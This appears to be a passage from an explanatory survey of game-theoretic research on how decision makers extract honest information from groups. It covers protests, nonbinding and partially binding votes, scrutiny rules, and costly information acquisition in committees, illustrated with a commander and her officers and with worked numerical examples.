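An activist investor who threatens to challenge management can make a nonbinding vote informative, but only if his interests conflict substantially with those of the other shareholders. Levit and Malenko also find cases in which a nonbinding vote conveys more information than a binding one, even though management can ignore it.

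### Protests

The managers and shareholders in that model may want different things, as the commander and her officers do in Wolinsky's. *Public Protests and Policy Making* (Battaglini, 2017) shows that information can fail to reach the decision maker even when the conflict is small. In its model, each citizen has a noisy signal about whether a policy should change and decides whether to protest. The policymaker sees how many people protest and then does what she thinks best. If the individual signals are not precise enough, protests cannot aggregate what citizens know, however many citizens there are.

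*Informal Elections with Dispersed Information* (Ekmekci and Lauermann, 2019) restates Battaglini's condition in a form that is easy to apply. Suppose the change is equally likely to be right or wrong, and each citizen's signal is correct 65 percent of the time. The citizens and the policymaker all want the change if it is right and oppose it if it is wrong, and differ only in how sure they need to be. Citizens want the change if it is more likely right than wrong, while the policymaker must be 80 percent sure, or odds of 4 to 1.

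One favourable signal multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, or 1.86, and one unfavourable signal divides them by the same number. Turnout is informative only if citizens with unfavourable signals are sometimes willing to stay home. To see whether they are, we can consider such a citizen when his protest would be pivotal.

- With his protest, turnout is just large enough to bring the policymaker to odds of 4 to 1.
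- One protester adds at most as much evidence as one favourable signal, so without him the odds are at least 4/1.86, or 2.15.
- His own unfavourable signal brings them down to 2.15/1.86, or 1.16.

People who receive an unfavourable signal still think the change is more likely right than wrong, so they all protest. The policymaker ignores turnout because it then gives no information about who received which signal.

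If the signals are correct 70 percent of the time, the same calculation gives 0.73, and a citizen with an unfavourable signal can be willing to stay home. Ekmekci and Lauermann prove that there are then equilibria in which the policymaker almost certainly makes the right choice if the population is large enough. Such equilibria exist whenever the signals are correct more than two thirds of the time, but if their accuracy is even slightly below that, a million citizens convey nothing.

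Honesty fails even though the two sides hardly disagree. If signals are 65 percent accurate, citizens would want the change when favourable signals outnumber unfavourable ones by at least one, and the policymaker would want it when the lead is at least three. They would disagree only if the lead were one or two, which almost never happens among a million people. Yet the policymaker never makes the change, so she is wrong half the time. She would do better to let any one citizen decide, or to bind herself to the result of a referendum.

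Conversation among citizens can solve the problem, as it does for Wolinsky's officers. In *Social Groups and the Effectiveness of Protests*, Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini (2020) let citizens share their signals within groups before deciding whether to protest, and also test the theory experimentally. Three unfavourable signals together divide the odds by 6.4, so a group of three whose signals are all unfavourable stays home even if the odds are otherwise 4 to 1. However, each group then acts as one person, which leaves the policymaker with fewer independent signals to count. Overconfidence can help in a similar way. A citizen who wrongly thinks his signal is right more than 80 percent of the time will follow it, which makes the protest more informative.

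### When taking part is costly

Battaglini's main result assumes that citizens give up nothing by protesting. In the simplest version of Ekmekci and Lauermann's 2019 model, each citizen gives up something to take part, such as time. The amount varies across citizens, ranging continuously upward from zero, and no block of citizens gives up exactly nothing. Information can then aggregate no matter how imprecise the signals are or how large the conflict is.

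A citizen with a favourable signal always has more to gain from protesting than one with an unfavourable signal, even if both want the change. In the example with 65 percent accuracy, the citizen with the favourable signal will bear a cost at least three times as high. If protesting has no cost for anyone, this difference doesn't affect behaviour and everyone protests. If costs vary, some citizens protest with a favourable signal but stay home with an unfavourable one. When low costs are evenly distributed, expected turnout is at least a third higher if the change is right than if it is wrong. In a large protest, this gap is much bigger than any chance variation, so the policymaker can tell whether the change is right.

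In this equilibrium, expected turnout grows no faster than the logarithm of the population. In a large country, nearly everyone therefore stays home, even among those with a favourable signal, so most citizens do not reveal what they know. The decision is still almost certainly right. In the version without costs, everyone is eager to take part, but the decision is no better than a guess. As in the other models, there is also an equilibrium in which the policymaker ignores the protest.

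Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini doubt that costs help much in practice. In a large crowd, one person's protest is so unlikely to matter that only citizens with costs very close to zero will act on their signals, and there may be few or no such citizens. If costs can take only a limited number of values, Battaglini's impossibility result still holds. They also point out that for any given number of citizens, signals can be so imprecise that no information gets through. This last point is compatible with Ekmekci and Lauermann's theorem, in which the precision of the signals is fixed and the population grows. The remaining disagreement is about whether enough people have tiny but positive costs, which can't be determined from either model.

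The theorem also requires that nobody protests for its own sake. Ekmekci and Lauermann's fuller model includes activists, who turn out whatever their signals because they enjoy protesting or have some other motive. The policymaker cannot tell them from the rest. How much she can learn depends on the ratio of citizens with costs close to zero to activists. Below a certain threshold, she learns nothing from turnout, even if citizens know for certain which policy is right. Just above it, the amount she can learn jumps, so a small increase in the number of activists can make an informative protest uninformative.

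A numerical example from the 2019 paper shows that activists can also lead more informed citizens to protest. Citizens know the right policy, which is worth 1 to each of them, and protesting lowers each one's payoff by 0.01. The policymaker again needs to be 80 percent sure. Without activists, an average of 4.6 citizens protest when the change is right. One protester is enough to convince her, so she makes a mistake only in the 1 percent of cases where nobody protests. If about 100 activists also turn out, she would not notice a handful of informed citizens. In the most informative equilibrium, about 42 informed citizens then protest, and the policymaker makes the change if she counts more than 123 people. She wrongly keeps the old policy about 6 percent of the time and wrongly changes it about 1 percent of the time. The activists make her decision worse, but by less than if the informed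 citizens had not responded.

*Information Aggregation in Large Protests* (Ekmekci and Lauermann, 2024), a later version, assumes that citizens are altruistic and consider what the right policy is worth to everyone. A sizeable share of them is then willing to protest even in a very large population. When protesting is costly and turnout is noisy, the existence of an informative equilibrium depends on the policymaker's *burden of proof*, the distance between how sure she is at the start and how sure she needs to be, and no longer on how much her standard differs from the citizens'. If costs shrink to almost nothing, that difference matters again. Costs are useful if citizens with either signal would want to tip the decision the same way, and only a hindrance if they would not. Strong feelings can be as harmful as low costs, because citizens who care enough will protest whatever their signals.

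The 2024 paper also covers the case where supporters of the old policy can hold their own protest. When the policymaker leans strongly towards the old policy and signals are imprecise, only the protest for change can attract informed participants. Even citizens whose signals are unfavourable to the change prefer it when a protest would tip the decision, so nobody wants to march against it.

Since 2011, American companies have had to hold nonbinding shareholder votes on executive pay, and regulators have debated whether institutional investors may abstain. Compulsory voting in effect removes the cost of taking part, since an investor can no longer save anything by abstaining. Ekmekci and Lauermann's 2019 results imply that if the board is biased, making everyone vote could leave it with no information, while a voluntary vote with a small cost would still convey some.

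## How does a rule fixed in advance extract information from a large group?

In some of these models, a policymaker learns nothing from a million people because they know she will do whatever looks best to her after hearing them. Suppose instead that our commander can commit in advance to a rule for acting on what she hears. The enemy is either strong or weak, with equal probability, and she wants to attack only if it is weak. Each of her n field officers has seen a noisy signal of the enemy's strength. None of them ever wants an attack, so each gets a payoff of 1 if she stays put and 0 if she attacks. If her rule were to follow the majority, every officer would say "strong" whatever he had seen.

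Gerardi and colleagues show that she can get honest reports even from these officers and still do what she wants nearly all the time. Each officer privately tells her whether the enemy is strong or weak, and which action he would like most. She has announced beforehand what she will do with the answers:

- With probability 1 − λ, she follows the majority.
- With probability λ, she draws one officer at random for scrutiny. If his report agrees with the majority, she takes the action he asked for. If it doesn't, she tosses a coin.

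An officer who has seen a weak enemy now has a reason to say so. If his colleagues are honest, most of them have probably seen a weak enemy too, so an honest report is his best chance of passing the check and preventing an attack. A false report could change the majority only if the others are evenly split.

He also has no reason to lie about which action he wants, because the commander uses that answer only if he passes the check, and then she does what he asked. So she doesn't need to know his preferences in advance.

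### The rule in symbols

Let d(a) be the probability that the commander would choose action a if she simply acted on the reports. Let mᵢ be 1 if officer i's report agrees with the majority and 0 if it doesn't. Let fᵢ(a) be 1 if a is the action officer i says he wants when the majority is right about the enemy, and 0 otherwise. With two possible actions, the rule selects a with probability

(1 − λ)·d(a) + (λ/n)·Σᵢ [mᵢ·fᵢ(a) + (1 − mᵢ)/2].

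Let P be the probability that an officer is pivotal, which here means that his colleagues are evenly split. Let D be the amount by which a lie lowers his expected payoff if the commander draws him. When his colleagues are honest, he stays honest if

(1 − λ)·P ≤ (λ/n)·D.

The left side is what he gains by tipping the majority, and the right side is what he loses by being more likely to fail the check. (His lie can also matter when she draws a colleague, but these effects cancel out when all the officers want the same thing.)

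### A few well-informed officers

Suppose three officers are each right 99 percent of the time. For any one of them, the other two contradict each other 2 percent of the time, so P is 0.02. An honest officer passes the check 99 percent of the time and a liar 3 percent of the time. An officer who fails loses half a point on average, so D is 0.48. The commander has to draw someone for scrutiny 11 percent of the time to keep all three honest.

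With five such officers, the other four split evenly only if two of them are mistaken, and scrutiny 0.6 percent of the time is enough. Scrutiny nearly always ends with the commander staying put, which is wrong half the time, so she decides wrongly in about 0.3 percent of cases. If she could not commit to a rule in advance, she would be wrong half the time.

Gerardi and colleagues' first proposition generalizes this. It covers any fixed number of experts, as long as there are at least three, and any margin of error. If every expert's signal is accurate enough, there is a rule of this kind under which honesty is an equilibrium and the action probabilities differ from those of the decision maker's ideal rule by less than that margin on average. Each expert must have a single favourite action in each state and prefer it to the others by at least some fixed amount, but the experts' preferences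 are otherwise unrestricted.

The ideal rule can also be almost anything. A cautious commander might want to attack only if all five officers say "weak", but then any one of them could block the attack. Gerardi and colleagues therefore have her treat the reports as unanimous whenever all but one agree. This seldom changes what she does, because a lone dissenter is rare when the officers are accurate.

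Honesty is also an equilibrium if the rule is to act on whatever at least two of three perfectly informed officers report, but each officer is then indifferent between lying and telling the truth. Scrutiny gives them a definite reason to be honest, and it still works if they sometimes make mistakes.

### Many poorly informed officers

Now suppose each officer is right only 60 percent of the time. The commander can make up for this by asking more officers, but each one then faces less scrutiny. If she draws one of the n officers for scrutiny 1 percent of the time, each officer's chance of being drawn is 0.01/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The scheme can work only if an officer's chance of being pivotal shrinks faster than that.

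Honest officers split about 60 to 40, so an even split becomes less likely as their number grows. Each extra pair of officers multiplies the chance of an even split by about 0.96 but hardly changes the chance of being drawn.

| Officers | Chance of being pivotal | Chance of being drawn if λ is 1% | Smallest λ that keeps them honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 92% |
| 501 | 0.0000013 | 0.00002 | 0.7% |
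| 1,001 | 0.00000000003 | 0.00001 | 0.00003% |

With 100 colleagues, an officer is about a hundred times more likely to be pivotal than to be drawn for scrutiny, so he lies. With 1,000 colleagues, his chance of being pivotal is about 3 in 100 billion, and his chance of being drawn is almost 300,000 times as high. Scrutiny is a weak test, since an honest report passes 60 percent of the time and a lie 40 percent, but it is now enough to make him report honestly. With 1,001 officers and λ at 1 percent, the commander makes the wrong decision about 0.5 percent of the time.

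According to the second proposition, the decision maker can get as close as she likes to her ideal rule by asking enough people, however weak their signals, as long as each state produces a different pattern of signals. A person's influence falls exponentially as the number of people, n, grows. The proof works as long as influence falls at least as fast as 1/n², because 1/n² eventually drops below λ/n for any fixed λ.

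This result relies on a fixed, finite list of states. In the earlier example with patrols, the enemy's strength could be any number between 0 and 1, and every number of "yes" reports was equally likely. If the commander sent n patrols and chose between two plans according to whether most of them said "yes", a patrol leader's chance of being pivotal would be about 1/n. As n grows, that chance falls no faster than the chance of being drawn. With officers who always want the same plan, the commander would have to use scrutiny at least two thirds of the time.

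### When agreeing with the majority is the wrong test

Simply comparing each report with the majority can reward dishonesty when signals are weak. Suppose everyone starts out 80 percent sure that the enemy is weak. An officer whose observations are right 60 percent of the time, and who sees a strong enemy, still thinks there is a 73 percent chance that it is weak. He expects most of his colleagues to report a weak enemy, so he is more likely to pass if he says "weak" too.

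Gerardi and colleagues solve this by making the reward depend on both what the officer said and whether the group confirms it. In this example, when the commander draws an officer, she takes the action he wants with the probabilities below, and otherwise chooses at random.

| His report | Group's reports point to a weak enemy | Group's reports point to a strong enemy |
|---|---|---|
| "Weak" | 0.986 | 0.164 |
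| "Strong" | 0.936 | 0.351 |

An officer who saw a strong enemy gets this reward with probability 0.777 if he says "strong" and 0.762 if he says "weak". One who saw a weak enemy gets it with probability 0.869 if he says "weak" and 0.853 if he says "strong". Saying "strong" lowers his chance of the reward a little if the enemy is weak and raises it by more if the enemy is strong, so it helps only an officer who thinks a strong enemy is fairly likely. The advantage of honesty is small, but with enough officers it outweighs the chance of being pivotal.

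The probabilities also depend on how much the officer cares about each state, which he reports himself. Two officers with different signals and different preferences could therefore look exactly alike, so the scheme needs a technical condition to rule this out. In the jury version of the model, such a match happens only by coincidence.

Suppose that 30 percent of honest officers see signs of a strong enemy when the enemy is strong, and 10 percent do when it is weak. The majority would report "weak" in both cases, so the commander instead compares the share of "strong" reports with the 30 percent and 10 percent she expects. One officer among a thousand changes that share by only a tenth of a percentage point, so he almost never changes her conclusion.

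### Informationally small people

Both propositions rest on *nonexclusive information*, an idea older than this scheme. *Implementation in differential information economies* (Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 1986) introduced it. A group has nonexclusive information if one can leave out any single person and still predict the relevant state from what the others know. For example, three officers who all know the enemy's strength have it, but two who have each seen something different do not.

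McLean and Postlewaite (2002), in *Informational Size and Incentive Compatibility*, made this a matter of degree. If one person lies while everyone else is honest, the lie changes the probabilities that an observer would assign to the states. The total shift is the sum of the sizes of these changes. The person's *informational size* is the smallest number ν such that, whatever he has seen and whatever he says instead, he assigns a probability of at most ν to his lie causing a shift of more than ν. He is *informationally small* if this number is close to zero.

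A person's informational size depends on what others know as well as on how good his own information is. An officer who is right 99 percent of the time has an informational size of 1 if the commander asks nobody else. If she also asks two equally accurate colleagues, his informational size falls to 0.02, although he knows as much as before. A person can be informationally small because others know nearly the same thing or because there are very many others, and Gerardi and colleagues' two propositions cover these two cases.

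McLean and Postlewaite studied trade rather than advice. In an example from their 1999 working paper of the same title, three sellers each own one unit of a good. In a good state, each unit is worth 20 to its seller and 23 to buyers. In a bad state, it is worth 4 to its seller and 7 to buyers. Only the sellers have information about the state, and each wants buyers to think it is good. The state that most sellers announce becomes the official estimate, which largely determines the price.

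| Seller's own announcement | Price if most announce "good" | Price if most announce "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 22 | 5 |
| "Bad" | 21 | 6 |

A seller with a bad signal who announces "good" loses 1 if the other two both announce "bad" and gains 1 if they both announce "good". If they disagree, his announcement decides the estimate and he gains 16. The other two rarely disagree when signals are accurate. Honesty is an equilibrium if each signal is right at least 97.1 percent of the time.

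McLean and Postlewaite could reward honesty with money because everyone wants more money. The commander can offer only her decision, and she can't tell whether an attack would reward or punish an officer until he tells her what he wants. McLean and Postlewaite's results also concern outcomes that are efficient for the people who hold the information. The commander can carry out an attack that every officer opposes, even though it may not be efficient for them.

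The scrutiny rule also differs from an ordinary election in that it serves the wishes of its designer rather than those of the voters. Gerardi and colleagues cite work by Feddersen and Pesendorfer showing that large elections choose the candidate who would win if all private information were public.

Informational smallness is not enough if people's information is unrelated, as in Wolinsky's model, because comparing one officer's report with the others' would not test his honesty.

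### What the commander has to know

Unlike Battaglini's method of dividing a question between experts, the scrutiny rule doesn't depend on knowing which way each expert is biased. The officers don't need to know each other's preferences either, because if they all report their signals honestly, each does best to report his preferences honestly too, whatever preferences the others report.

The officers don't need to know exactly how the commander will use their reports. The size of the group and the accuracy of the signals determine whether the scheme works, and the requirements on both are the same for every ideal rule she might have.

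Gerardi and colleagues assume conditionally independent signals but argue that the scheme doesn't depend on that assumption. If officers tend to make the same mistakes, each is more likely to agree with the majority and less likely to be pivotal, so honesty becomes more attractive. The exception is a faction whose members all see exactly the same thing, because they may gain by lying together.

The commander needs to know the lowest accuracy she can expect from any officer. Gerardi and colleagues point out that she can always play safe by using scrutiny more often, but in a medium-sized group she may have to use it much more often. With 501 officers who are right 60 percent of the time, scrutiny 0.7 percent of the time is enough. If they are right only 55 percent of the time, she has to use it 97 percent of the time, so she can almost never use her own rule. She can solve this by asking more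 officers, but she would need about 2,200 of them to bring scrutiny down to 1 percent of the time.

### Where the scheme can break down

Suppose 600 of 1,001 officers report a weak enemy. The commander draws an officer who agrees with them and who asks her to stay put. She is almost certain that she should attack, but her rule forbids it. If the officers expect her to break the rule in this situation, scrutiny no longer influences them and they all say "strong" again.

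Gerardi and colleagues call the decision maker's ability to commit to a rule crucial, and they suggest some situations where this is realistic. A legal system fixes the rules for juries before any juror hears the evidence. A decision maker who faces a series of similar decisions, each with a new group of experts, may keep to the rule to protect her reputation. The officers can also carry out the random draw themselves, using a procedure that none of them can bias. They then don't have to trust her to draw fairly, but she still has to obey the result.

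There is also a dishonest equilibrium, in which all the officers say "strong" whatever they have seen. The commander then never attacks, which is what they want. An officer who honestly said "weak" would be alone, so he couldn't change the majority and would fail the check if she drew him. Gerardi and colleagues acknowledge that experts may prefer such an equilibrium. They note that one can often amend similar schemes to remove the dishonest equilibria, but they leave open whether that is possible here.

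This is a serious weakness in the commander's case, because the officers don't have to conspire to reach the dishonest equilibrium. Each only has to expect the others to say "strong", and they all know they would be better off if everyone did. The weakness matters less if the experts disagree about what they want, since they have no obvious lie to settle on.

Groups can also collude within the honest equilibrium. Gerardi and colleagues describe their scheme in the published abstract as immune to manipulation by small groups, but in the text they say it is not immune to coalitions, only far less sensitive to them than many other schemes. The smallest coalition that can gain by lying grows without limit as the group gets larger. With 1,001 officers who are each right 60 percent of the time, about 170 would have to say "strong" regardless of what they saw to overturn a typical majority for "weak".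 Somewhat fewer may be enough to make the attempt worthwhile, because each member risks so little by lying.

In a small group, the commander has to use scrutiny more often to deter coalitions than to deter officers from lying alone. We saw that scrutiny 0.6 percent of the time deters any one of five highly accurate officers from lying alone. Suppose two of them see a weak enemy and agree to say "strong". They succeed if any of the other three has made a mistake, which happens about 3 percent of the time. To deter them, the commander has to use scrutiny about 13 percent of the time. This figure falls as the officers become more accurate.

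Gerardi and colleagues also warn that people whose reports hardly matter have little reason to pay for information, so the scheme suits experts who are already informed.

### When the decision maker is only partly bound

Many decision makers are only partly bound by a vote. Shareholders may set a ceiling on executive pay and leave the rest to the board. Italian voters can repeal a law without choosing what replaces it. *Referenda and Partial Commitment in Policy-Making* (Heese, 2026) studies votes like these, which restrict the policies a decision maker may choose.

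The policy x is a number between 0 and 1, and the state is 1 if change is right and 0 if it is wrong. Everyone's payoff is x/2 if change is right and −x/2 if it is wrong. The electorate is large, and voters have noisy signals and differing initial opinions. Some are partisans who always vote the same way, but the partisans on each side make up less than half of the electorate. The decision maker sees the share of "yes" votes and picks a policy from those the result allows.

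Suppose the possible policies are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and the decision maker starts out 60 percent sure that change is right. If she knew the state, her expected payoff would be 0.3. Heese compares rules by the share of this payoff that each guarantees her as the number of voters grows, even in the worst equilibrium and under any pattern of information.

| Effect of the vote | Guaranteed share of the full payoff |
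|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| Too few "yes" votes rule out a policy of 1 | 90% |
| A majority decides whether to leave 0, and the decision maker chooses how far to go | 93% |
| A majority chooses between 0 and 1 | 100% |

If the vote has no effect, there is an equilibrium in which it conveys no information and she chooses 1. Letting voters veto only the highest policy raises her guaranteed share from 33 to 90 percent.

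Heese proves that with this rule the decision maker learns the state in every equilibrium as the electorate grows. This holds even if her initial opinion differs greatly from most voters', which can rule out any informative equilibrium when a vote has no binding effect. Even this small veto power prevents an equilibrium in which the votes convey nothing. Suppose there were one. The decision maker would choose the highest policy available, which is 1 normally and 0.9 after a veto, so a vote would matter only when it decided whether the veto took effect. A voter would learn nothing about the state from being in that position. If he thought both states equally likely, he would therefore follow his signal, as would others with similar opinions, and the votes would convey information, contradicting the assumption.

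She can still lose some of the payoff if voters use their power badly. If they veto the highest policy when it is the right one, she chooses 0.9 and loses only a tenth of the payoff. With a finer list of policies, she would lose even less. The rule in the third row, which Heese calls a *gateway referendum*, is slightly better. The proof needs a simple majority because it ensures that a large electorate never keeps the status quo when change is right. At worst, voters demand change when it is wrong, and she then chooses 0.1.

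Giving the voters more power is not always better. Suppose a "no" majority limits her to policies of at most 0.5 and a "yes" majority to policies of at least 0.5. Heese describes a deadlock in which people are more likely to vote "yes" when change is wrong. A low "yes" vote then makes her want a policy above 0.5, which she cannot choose, and a high "yes" vote makes her want one below 0.5, which she cannot choose either. She chooses 0.5 whatever the vote, so no voter has a reason to behave differently. She gets 17 percent of the full payoff, about half what she would get by ignoring the voters.

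The last row of the table shows that full commitment does best in this model, so Heese's case for minimal commitment applies only to decision makers who keep some discretion. But he also finds that the advantage of full commitment is fragile. Suppose a majority vote between 0 and 1 binds the decision maker 99 percent of the time and leaves her free to choose the other 1 percent. Suppose also that 62 percent of voters receive a favourable signal if change is right and 58 percent if it is wrong, and that they all vote accordingly. When free to choose, the decision maker would change her mind at a "yes" vote of about 60 percent. Typical results are much closer to that figure than to 50 percent, so a pivotal voter has almost certainly changed the decision maker's mind rather than which side has the majority. If voters' initial opinions are close to hers, they are therefore content to follow their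 signals, as they would in a poll. But "yes" then wins a majority whether change is right or wrong, and the decision maker has to adopt the change at least 99 percent of the time, even though she can tell from the vote whether it is right.

Heese's voters, apart from the partisans, want what the decision maker wants once they know the state. He extends the results to electorates where some people want the opposite, but only if the overall "yes" vote responds to incentives in a consistent direction. His model doesn't cover a commander whose officers all oppose an attack in every state, because the officers would all be partisans for the same side. To learn anything from them, she needs the stronger commitment that scrutiny requires.

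## What happens when each member must pay to become informed?

The officers in the last section had already seen the enemy, so the commander only had to make them report honestly. If they have to go out and look first, she also has to make them go.

When information is free, large groups can decide well without a special scheme. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1997), in *Voting Behavior and Information Aggregation in Elections With Private Information*, show that large elections choose the candidate who would win if all private information were public. This holds even though the share of voters whose vote depends on their signal falls to zero as the electorate grows, much like the honest share in a large poll. They also find that the result generally fails if the distribution from which voters' preferences are drawn is itself uncertain.

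These voters get their signals without effort, but a juror has to follow the testimony and a referee has to read the paper. In *Information Acquisition in Committees*, Gerardi and Yariv (2007) ask what a decision maker should do when members must make an effort to become informed and nobody can see who has done so.

### Is the last signal worth its cost?

Suppose the commander and her officers now want the same thing. The enemy is either weak or strong. Each of them gets a payoff of 0 from a correct decision, −q from attacking a strong enemy, and −(1 − q) from staying put against a weak one. So they all want to attack if the probability that the enemy is weak is above q.

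Each officer can spend a night scouting, which costs him c and gives him a finding that is right with probability p. The findings are conditionally independent. An officer can instead stay in his tent and invent a report without anyone knowing. The commander chooses how many officers to appoint and commits to a rule for using their reports. She cares about the decision but not about the officers' cost of scouting.

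Let γ(k) be the probability that she attacks when k of the n officers report a weak enemy. Let P(weak) and P(strong) be the probabilities of the two states before anyone scouts, and define

f(k) = (1 − q)·P(weak)·pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ − q·P(strong)·(1 − p)ᵏpⁿ⁻ᵏ.

This is positive when k findings of a weak enemy out of n justify an attack. All the officers scout and report honestly if

Σₖ C(n − 1, k)·f(k + 1)·[γ(k + 1) − γ(k)] ≥ c

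and

Σₖ C(n − 1, k)·f(k)·[γ(k) − γ(k + 1)] ≥ c,

where k runs from 0 to n − 1 and C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to pick k of an officer's colleagues. The first condition makes scouting better than staying in and always saying "strong". The second makes it better than always saying "weak". Together they also take care of honesty, because an officer who gains at least c by reporting what he saw has no reason to report the opposite.

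The obvious rule is to attack whenever f(k) is positive, which makes the best use of the findings. Gerardi and Yariv show that this rule gets n officers to scout only if the nth finding improves the expected payoff by at least c. This is because an officer who doesn't scout can choose his invented report so that the commander decides exactly as she would have with n − 1 findings. He then loses only the value of one finding and saves c.

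In one of their examples, the two states are equally likely, p is 0.85, q is 0.52 and c is 0.035. The payoffs below leave out the cost of scouting.

| Officers who scout | Expected payoff | Gain from the last officer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2400 | |
| 1 | −0.0750 | 0.165 |
| 2 | −0.0725 | 0.003 |
| 3 | −0.0304 | 0.042 |
| 4 | −0.0294 | 0.001 |
| 5 | −0.0133 | 0.016 |

The second officer adds almost nothing, because he can change the decision only by contradicting the first, which makes the odds even again and the two options almost equally good. A third officer breaks such ties. His finding is worth 0.042, which is more than the 0.035 he would save by staying in, so a committee of three works. In a committee of five, an officer will stay in and say "strong", because this lowers everyone's payoff by only 0.016 and saves him 0.035. The best committee has three members however many officers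 are available.

The failure in this example comes from free riding, since nobody wants to deceive the commander. Each officer weighs the night he would give up against his own share of the benefit and ignores the benefit to everyone else.

The problem disappears if the commander can see who has scouted. Gerardi and Yariv point out that she could promise to use the statistically best rule if everyone goes, and to do the opposite of what the findings support if anyone stays in. With many officers, staying in would turn an almost certainly correct decision into an almost certainly wrong one. In the example, this would lower the shirker's payoff by about 0.5, so even a thousand officers would all scout. The officers must believe she would carry out the threat, although she would never have to.

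### Rules that sometimes ignore the evidence

If the commander can't see who has scouted, she can still increase what an officer loses by shirking if she commits to making a few mistakes. Suppose a night of scouting lowers an officer's payoff by 0.045 instead of 0.035. A third finding is worth only 0.042, so under the statistically best rule she can motivate just one officer, and her payoff is −0.075.

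Suppose she appoints three officers and announces that if exactly two of them report a weak enemy, she will stay put 2.8 percent of the time, even though attacking would be better. All three then scout, and her payoff is −0.032. The deliberate mistakes lower her payoff by less than 0.002, and committing to them gets her two more findings.

The rule works because two-to-one counts are more common when somebody shirks. If all three officers scout, exactly two report a weak enemy 19 percent of the time. If one stays in and always says "strong", this happens 37 percent of the time. The mistake is also worse when someone shirks, because both officers who looked saw a weak enemy. The threat therefore hurts a shirker much more than it hurts a committee that has done its work.

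Gerardi and Yariv prove that the best arrangement always includes deliberate mistakes if the cost of scouting is low enough and there are more officers than the statistically best rule can motivate to scout. They extend the result to officers who decide at random whether to scout. The result doesn't hold at every cost. In their example with a cost of 0.035, the commander could get five officers to scout only by overruling the majority in more than half of all three-to-two splits. Her payoff would then be −0.045, worse than the −0.0304 she gets from three officers and no mistakes.

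When the commander should make these mistakes depends on how accurate the findings are. If they are very accurate, she should err when the reports are almost evenly divided, since this rarely happens if everyone has scouted. Now suppose she leans towards staying put and the findings are so weak that only a unanimous report of a weak enemy would justify an attack. If scouting costs slightly too much for the statistically best rule to work, she should sometimes attack when every officer reports a *strong* enemy. Officers in such a committee are tempted to report "strong" without scouting, and the risk of a mistaken attack makes that dangerous.

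The best committee size can also rise and then fall as members become more accurate. In another of Gerardi and Yariv's examples, it is 13 members when findings are right 55 percent of the time, 24 at 65 percent and 15 at 75 percent. A commander who insists on the statistically best rule may prefer less accurate scouts. In one case she can motivate ten scouts who are right 85 percent of the time but only four who are right 95 percent of the time, and she does very slightly better with the ten. If she can use any rule, better scouts never hurt her, because she can always add noise to their reports.

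### A limit on influence

Even with deliberate mistakes, a committee can usefully grow only so large. Gerardi and Yariv show that for any given accuracy, cost and stakes, adding officers beyond a certain number is useless, whatever rule the commander chooses. An officer pays for a finding only if it is likely enough to change the decision. In the example where a finding costs 0.035, a wrong decision costs him at most 0.52, so his report must change the decision at least 6.7 percent of the time. The scrutiny rule for large groups would fail here because it relies on each officer having almost no influence.

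No rule can give everyone in a large group much influence. Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky (1996), in *Pivotal Players and the Characterization of Influence*, prove that influence is greatest under simple majority rule with signals that all follow the same distribution. They conclude that the number of people whose influence exceeds a given threshold has a ceiling that doesn't depend on the size of the group.

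In the simplest case, each report is equally likely to be "yes" or "no". Under majority rule among n people, the chance that one person's report decides the outcome is then about 0.8/√n, or 8 percent in a group of 99 and 0.8 percent in a group of 9,999. If each person's report must have at least a 10 percent chance of deciding the outcome, a designer can achieve this for about 60 people by letting them vote and ignoring everyone else, but no rule can achieve it for 600.

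A short argument about variance gives a similar bound. If the reports are independent, the squares of everyone's influence sum to at most 1, so no more than 100 people can have an influence of 10 percent. *A note on the number of α-pivotal players* (Becker, 2012) uses an argument of this kind. Its bound is weaker than Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky's, but it requires only that any two people's information be independent, so it applies to some groups that theirs does not.

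### How bad is a committee that is too large?

A commander who doesn't know exactly what scouting costs cannot calculate the best group size, but Koriyama and Szentes (2007), in *A Resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, argue that this is often not a serious problem. The theorem is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who argued in 1785 that large groups combine scattered information better than small ones.

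In their model, the members again share the same goal, and each decides privately whether to buy a signal. The committee then makes the best decision that the signals support and makes no intentional mistakes. Koriyama and Szentes think this assumption is right for people who deliberate and agree on what they want. They also count the members' costs when they compare committees. Up to a certain committee size, everyone buys a signal. Larger committees have many equilibria, and in some of them members buy signals with some probability. The best committee size is either this limit or one member more.

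Their main result is that a committee larger than the best size, however large, does better even in its worst equilibrium than a committee two members smaller than the best size. They suggest making the committee as large as possible if it has to deal with many kinds of question.

The guarantee depends on how quickly additional signals lose their value. Each signal must add less than the one before, and the proportional drop must get smaller each time. Signals that can take any value on a scale sometimes meet this condition. Suppose an officer who scouts brings back a number that is scattered around 1 if the enemy is weak and around −1 if it is strong, with a standard deviation of 1. The two states are equally likely, either mistake costs 0.5 and scouting costs 0.01. If the committee has three officers, all of them scout, and the commander's payoff is −0.021. If the committee is huge, there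 is an equilibrium in which every officer scouts with the same tiny probability and about four scout on average. The commander's payoff is then −0.020, so her decision is no worse than with three officers.

Koriyama and Szentes prove that signals with only two values, such as "weak" and "strong", never meet the condition. Gerardi and Yariv's example shows why, because the gains fall to 0.003, rise to 0.042, fall to 0.001 and rise to 0.016. A huge committee can do worse there than a single officer. In one equilibrium, about two officers scout on an average night, nobody scouts on 13 percent of nights, and the commander's payoff is −0.079, compared with −0.075 from a single officer. The advice to err on the large side is therefore safer when committee members bring back graded judgments than when they bring back only a yes or no.

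### Buying a little information

An officer in these models either buys a whole signal or buys nothing. In a 2006 model by César Martinelli, people choose how much to learn. A signal that is right with probability ½ + x costs c(x), the right decision is worth 1 to everyone and the wrong one 0, and a majority vote decides. A voter keeps learning until the marginal cost of accuracy equals the chance that the others are tied:

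c′(x) = P(tie).

The chance of a tie shrinks as the group grows, so everyone learns less. Whether the group still learns enough depends on the shape of the cost function near zero. The table compares costs of 1.5x² and 3x³, under which a person deciding alone is right equally often.

| Group size | Each voter right, cost 1.5x² | Majority right, cost 1.5x² | Each voter right, cost 3x³ | Majority right, cost 3x³ |
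|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 101 | 52.4% | 68% | 56.3% | 90% |
| 10,001 | 50.2% | 68% | 51.0% | 98% |
| 1,000,001 | 50.02% | 68% | 50.1% | 99.7% |

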